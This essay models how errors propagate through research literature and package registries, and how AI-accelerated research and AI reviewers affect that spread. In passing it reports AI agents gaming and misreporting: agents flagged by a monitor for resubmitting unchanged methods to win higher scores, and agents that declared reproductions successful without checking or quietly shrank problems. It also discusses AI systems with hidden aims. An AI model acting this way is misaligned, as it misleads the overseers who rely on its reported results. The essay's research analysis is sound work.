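Software has some of the records that research lacks. Registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, list the packages that each package depends on and the date of every release. Security advisories identify the versions with a known flaw and usually the version that fixed it. A modeller can therefore count dependencies and measure how long repairs took without interpreting citations.

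Counting every dependent package as vulnerable would repeat the mistake of counting every citing paper as contaminated, since a program may include a package without ever running the faulty part. How a repair spreads depends on which versions a program accepts. If the program accepts any compatible version of a package, the next installation may pick up the repaired one automatically, so fixing the original can fix its dependents too. If the program requires one exact version, it keeps the flaw until someone updates that requirement, and the dependents need repairing one at a time. The first case is like withdrawing a whole line of errors at once. The second is like exposing only the original error, which is nearly always what happens with papers.

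Registries also let researchers estimate in retrospect what share of new releases was contaminated. For example, an advisory issued in 2026 can show that a 2022 release was already vulnerable when it came out. Flaws that nobody has found yet would still be missing from the estimate.

### Predicting contamination in one graph

The evidence is most consistent about the first step. People and AI agents readily repeat a claim from a source they use directly, and formal rejection reduces that use without ending it. The later steps are less clear. The Narayan claim stopped after one generation, whereas the planted errors reached whole teams of agents. One likely reason is that agents receive earlier messages as the starting point for their own work, while researchers choose what to rely on and usually cite far more than they need.

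None of the studies above estimates U for a field and then checks whether the predicted contamination appears. Such a test could start with publicly rejected results. People who don't know whether the later papers held up would sort them into those that depended on a rejected result and those that only mentioned it. Auditors would then try to reproduce the conclusions of both groups. The papers that only mention a result make a good comparison because they cover the same subject and often appear in the same journals, so paper mills and batch retractions would affect both groups. If 50% of the dependent papers and 10% of the others turned out to be wrong, 50 papers in each group would be enough to show the difference clearly.

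The second stage would test the prediction for the whole field. Researchers would estimate ε and U from one period, calculate the share of contaminated results expected in the next, and audit a random sample of the new results. In the running example, the models predict that 9.5% of new results are contaminated, against 5% if errors never pass from one result to another. Distinguishing between these two rates would take about 220 audited results, assuming that the audits are perfect and ε is already known. A package registry or a shared repository in which AI agents declare their dependencies would be an easy place to start, because researchers would not have to guess from citations what a result depends on.

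## When faster AI research makes contamination run away

AI can speed up the writing of papers without speeding up every check on them. How far contamination then spreads depends mainly on the checks that stay slow. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations.)

### A lag with a fixed part

Suppose a year and a half of the running example's two-year detection lag is work that AI speeds up along with the research, such as rereading a proof or rerunning an analysis. The other six months is waiting that nobody can shorten, perhaps for an outside laboratory to repeat an experiment. If research speeds up by a factor of s, the growth rate becomes 0.1s and the lag becomes 1.5/s + 0.5 years, so

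g × L = 0.1s × (1.5/s + 0.5) = 0.15 + 0.05s.

If the whole lag shrank in proportion to s, g × L would stay at 0.2 and errors would spread as before, only sooner. The product grows because six months of the lag are fixed.

With three load-bearing inputs per result, the three thresholds derived earlier fall at g × L values of one third, one half and one. Lines of errors therefore survive once the speed-up reaches about 3.7. Above a speed-up of 7, the contaminated share grows from any starting level, and at 17 contamination takes over. The table uses the earlier assumptions of even reuse, exponential lags and a 5% error rate.

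| Speed-up, s | Lag | g × L | U | Contaminated share of live results | Contaminated share of new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 12 months | 0.30 | 0.69 | 3.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 0.40 | 0.86 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 7 | 8.6 months | 0.50 | 1.00 | 18% | 48% |
| 10 | 7.8 months | 0.65 | 1.18 | 49% | 87% |
| 17 | 7.1 months | 1.00 | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |

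At a sevenfold speed-up, people find errors nearly three times as quickly as before, but almost half of new results are contaminated. Someone who tracked only how long it takes to find errors would think the field was becoming more reliable.

Contamination also arrives sooner. With an eight-year lag and the old growth rate, a field took a little over fifty years to have half of its live results contaminated. If everything happens thirteen times as fast, g × L is still 0.8, but the field reaches that point in about four years.

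The thresholds are lower if lags vary less. If every error took equally long to find, U would reach one at a speed-up of about 5 instead of 7. The thresholds are also lower if checkers can't keep up with the extra output, because an overloaded queue lengthens the lag.

### What moves the threshold

With the running example's growth rate, the speed-up at which contamination runs away is

[1/(m − 1) − 0.1 × the part that speeds up]/(0.1 × the fixed part),

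where both parts of the lag are in years. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the running example | Speed-up at which U reaches one |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Two load-bearing inputs per result | 17 |
| Four load-bearing inputs per result | 3.7 |
| Fixed part of three months | 14 |
| Fixed part of one year | 3.5 |
| No other delay besides the fixed six months | 10 |
| Error rate of 1% | 7 |

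Halving the fixed part of the delay helps more than eliminating the other eighteen months. A laboratory that wants to speed up safely should therefore focus on the check that speeds up least as research accelerates, even if that check accounts for a small part of today's delay.

The number of inputs matters about as much but is harder to control, because there are good reasons for results in a mature field to build on more than one earlier finding. The error rate still matters, but mainly below the threshold. Cutting it from 5% to 1% lowers the contaminated share of new results from 25% to 6% at a fivefold speed-up, but only from 87% to 85% at a tenfold speed-up.

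### A jump in output and a lasting acceleration

All of these figures depend on the acceleration lasting, with output staying at s times its old ratio to the live literature. This is a demanding assumption because, in a clean field, a tenfold speed-up of this kind means that output more than doubles every year at first.

Suppose instead that output jumps tenfold once and then goes back to growing by 10% a year, with the lag down to 7.8 months. If researchers choose evenly among live results, U rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.88 after about eight months, falls back to 0.5 after three and a half years, and eventually settles at 0.18. U falls because people have time to check the burst of new results as it ages. Even a twentyfold jump keeps U above one for only about nine months.

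This recovery depends on people going back to older work. If the ages of inputs follow an exponential distribution with an average of A years, U exceeds one whenever A is less than (m − 1) × L. With three inputs and a lag of 7.8 months, that happens when inputs average less than 16 months old. AI agents that share a repository may build on results from last week, in which case U stays at 2.9 whether or not output keeps growing. Even if only one input per result is that recent and the other two come evenly from the whole literature, U settles at 1.09, which is still above one.

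A company that multiplies its output once and keeps drawing on well-tested results is therefore much better off than one whose agents pass half-tested findings to one another at a constant rate, but an observer couldn't tell the two apart from output figures alone.

### How fast AI research is going

The most quoted measures of speed come from the companies that build the systems. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says that, by its own models' ratings, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), says that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined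 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

These are all self-reported, and none is an estimate of s. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much code as they used to and Claude wrote 80% of the total, there would be five times as much code as before. But staff may now review code instead of writing it, and findings may not grow in proportion to code.

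Mathematics offers a more concrete example. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, all written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

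Lean can check a formal proof before anyone builds on the result, but a person still has to read the manuscript to confirm that the formal statement matches it. For results without a Lean proof, the lag depends on how soon mathematicians check them. At two weeks each, a hundred such manuscripts would take one mathematician about four years.

### Which checks speed up

Formal proofs, software tests and reruns of an analysis mainly need computing time, so they should speed up about as much as the research does. The checks in the cumulative knowledge process should too, because people make them whenever they build on a result.

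Rerunning published research already takes much less work than it used to. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 60 published papers in computational quantum science and asked them to reproduce a chosen figure from each. In 18 of the papers, the text, code and published figures did not fully agree. One reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity whose variance cannot exceed 0.25, because the code had calculated the variance of something else. Experts could resolve the problems in the other 17, often by finding a step that the paper left out. After that, the best agent reproduced about 93% of the 59 papers without unresolved problems, and the weakest combination of agent and model reproduced 19%.

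The experts' part of this work is harder to speed up. A failed reproduction can mean that the paper is wrong or that the agent made a mistake. Du and colleagues saw agents declare success without comparing their result with the paper's, substitute a less computationally demanding calculation, or shrink the problem without saying so. An expert has to determine whether the paper or the agent is at fault before anyone publicly rejects the paper. Even a successful rerun leaves the paper's assumptions and data unchecked.

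Tracing an error to the results that depend on it can also get faster, at least within one project. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that records which experiment tests each hypothesis and which finding supports each claim. When an inspection finds a weak link, the agent redoes everything built on it, and undoes the repair if it makes things worse. This is close to withdrawing a whole line of errors at once. The agent adequately supported 38% of its claims, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Most claims still lacked adequate support, and an agent can only repair the faults that its inspection recognises.

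Other checks have to wait for something outside the computer. An independent laboratory has to order materials and find staff, cells take time to grow, and a drug's side effects may take years to show. In software and AI, some faults appear only after many people have used a product for months. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that science's final check is contact with nature, such as a patient whose recovery doesn't match the prediction, and that automation keeps adding steps between researchers and that contact.

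### Can AI checkers keep up?

The low cost of AI review is a good argument that checking will keep pace with output. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, paid about 30 cents a paper for reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a major AI conference, has already run AI reviews on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. If AI checks every result before anyone builds on it, the number of checkers matters little compared with the share of errors they miss.

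Suppose such a check catches a share d of contaminated results, whatever the origin of their errors, and that slower checks find the rest as before. This multiplies U by 1 − d. U then stays below one at any speed if

d > 1 − 1/m,

which is two thirds for three inputs per result. A checker doesn't have to be perfect to prevent runaway contamination, however fast research becomes.

The best systems find more than two thirds of planted errors. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71 of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers. The best found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. Performance varied widely by model, with three leading models differing by about 50 percentage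 points when given the same instructions.

Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a test on 91 errors that authors had confirmed in 83 published papers. No model found more than 21% of them, and at that rate U could still reach 2.4. The test dates from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in ordinary papers.

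Both benchmarks also plant the mistake in the paper under review. When an error is inherited, the new paper's own reasoning may be flawless, so a check could catch most fresh mistakes and almost no inherited ones. Suppose the running example moves at ten times its original speed, with a check that catches 71% of errors before reuse. If the check works equally well on inherited errors, U falls from 1.18 to 0.34 and about 8% of new results are contaminated. If it catches only fresh mistakes, it has the same effect as a lower error rate, so U stays at 1.18 and 85% of the new results that pass the check are contaminated.

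The closest available evidence suggests that inherited errors are hard to catch. One type of error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted was a false account of what a cited paper found. In astrophysics, their own system, which downloads and reads the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, the best systems caught 60%, perhaps because that literature was already in the models' training data. These errors can be found by comparing a paper's description with its source, but finding an inherited error requires discovering that the source itself is wrong.

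### Errors that no checker can see

Jeannot makes a more basic objection. He argues that science corrects itself because the people who check results are largely independent of those who produce them. If the same underlying models write the hypotheses, run the analyses and check the conclusions, they share blind spots, and one AI's replication of another's work is only "an echo". He also warns that future models will train on flawed results, so errors from one generation would become assumptions in the next.

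Let v be the share of errors that no checker can ever see, and let F₀ be the share of inputs that researchers use before anyone would have caught a visible error in them. Then

F = v + (1 − v) × F₀.

The table shows the resulting U with three inputs per result.

| Share of errors invisible to every checker | U at the original speed | U at ten times the speed | U if people catch every visible error at once |
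|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 7% | 0.68 | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.60 |
| 33% | 1.33 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

At the original speed, contamination runs away if at least a fifth of errors are invisible to checking. If checking catches all other errors immediately, the threshold rises to a third.

This calculation gives each contaminated result the same chance of being invisible, whatever errors it inherited. But if checkers can't see an error in a dataset, they probably can't see it in conclusions drawn from that dataset. Invisible errors then form a separate lineage with an F of one and a U of three, and they run away however rare they are. Suppose 7% of fresh mistakes are invisible, so 0.35% of new results contain one, and people catch all other errors immediately. Invisible errors will then contaminate half of the live literature after 34 years at the original speed,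 or after less than three and a half years at ten times that speed.

An error that every AI misses will still come to light eventually, perhaps because it causes a bridge sensor to fail or a drug trial to disappoint. For these errors, the lag is the time until something outside the AI system exposes them. At ten times the original speed, U exceeds one if this time averages more than six months.

A discovery of this kind can also expose other errors, because once somebody identifies a blind spot, developers can add a check for it and run it over the whole literature in days. This reveals errors of that type all at once, including those in results nobody had suspected. People catch their shared mistakes in the same way, but more slowly. This is probably the best reply to Jeannot, but it requires somebody to find the first case by other means.

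### How often models err together

Litvak's experiment estimates v directly, though on a small scale. All the systems together missed 7 of the 100 errors. If their failures had been independent, the eleven systems he lists would together have missed only about one error in 6,500. Running the same model three times added nothing, while combining different models helped a lot.

All seven missed errors were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and reported all their measures. No system flagged either omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions are the hardest reasoning errors for both people and models, because the text contains nothing visibly wrong. Human reviewers might also have missed some of the seven. If so, shared training data is not the only reason the systems missed the same errors.

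Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, puts the actual figure at about 60%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, more worryingly, between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

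Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because even unrelated models will choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining excess agreement was between 9% and 17% of its possible maximum. It was lowest for pairs of models whose patterns of wording differed most, which suggests that a laboratory could choose its checkers partly by measuring how differently they write.

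Error correlations are much higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. One of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old. Forecasting also differs from checking, because models that know equally little about the future may all make the same cautious guess.

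Models' errors seem to coincide less when they act as checkers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models judged whether other agents had met a list of requirements, and their mistakes overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. That may still be more than chance, since the mistakes of two independent checkers that are each wrong 15% of the time would overlap by about 8%.

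Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess the criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers therefore raises fewer distinct criticisms than its size suggests, though some agreement is good, since good reviewers should notice the same serious flaw. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, so a mixed panel should find more than either kind alone.

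Having a different model check a model's work seems to help. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one version of Claude had apparently produced. A review by the same model in a fresh session, plus one by a different model, caught 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the same model. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song is the only author and warns that some of the records are incomplete. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also finds that checks by a different family of models are often more useful than checks by the same family.

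These measures can't be put on a single scale. The model depends on the share of errors that every available checker misses, and only the 7% figure, from ten psychology papers with planted errors, comes close to measuring that. Whether 7% is harmless or enough to contaminate a field depends on how easy it is to spot the later errors that an invisible error causes, which nobody has measured.

### Alignment research

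Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of its results are quick to test, while others concern how a system will behave in situations that haven't happened yet. AI speeds up work on the two kinds by very different amounts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied experiments that give quick results. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five tests. It then posted the result so the other agents could build on it.

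For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. Where experienced researchers had suggested methods, the agents beat the best of those methods after about six hours on average, although the researchers had no chance to refine theirs. The monitoring system flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

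A method that doesn't work scores poorly within the hour, so such errors have almost no time to spread. But every method also depends on the tests measuring the right thing. A flaw in the tests would affect all the agents at once without lowering their scores. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single test did not carry over to other tests, so they used several. They did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

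They also expect the pace to slow. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days on end, and testing for those takes many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The fixed part of the lag reflects the same problem. Suppose it takes six months of real use to show whether a fix works, and each 48-hour search starts from the best method of the last one. By the time a bad fix is discovered, about 90 rounds of research will have built on it.

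Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the harder kind of alignment research is especially vulnerable. They are concerned with honest mistakes, not sabotage. In most sciences, people eventually find an error because something built on it fails. Researchers can't rely on this when they judge whether a powerful AI is safe, because an error might come to light only after developers release the AI, when the failure could be a catastrophe.

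They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also worry about agents inventing their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in such a measure would pass to all the research that tries to improve the score. In the models, a flawed measure is a contaminated result with very heavy reuse and a long lag, which is the most damaging combination.

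The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine uses each generation of AI to help judge whether the next one is safe, so each judgement relies on the one before it. If each of ten judgements in a row had a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, and nobody caught the mistake in between, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%.

A safety judgement can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new system has no hidden aims, and all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose the chance of hidden aims was 50% before the papers, and that each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system has no hidden aims and 50% likely to be reassuring if it does. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results bring the chance of hidden aims down to 0.1%. But suppose there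 is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that all the papers would then be reassuring whether or not the system had hidden aims. The same ten results then bring the chance down only to 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it further.

As one remedy, they suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information. A second agent would test how much information was preserved by trying to predict the original findings from the new studies. People could then check those few studies thoroughly. They also propose a contest in which one team hides errors in a collection of alignment papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The contest would measure how many errors the checkers miss. If some of the errors were hidden in papers that others build on, it could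 also measure how often checkers notice an inherited error.
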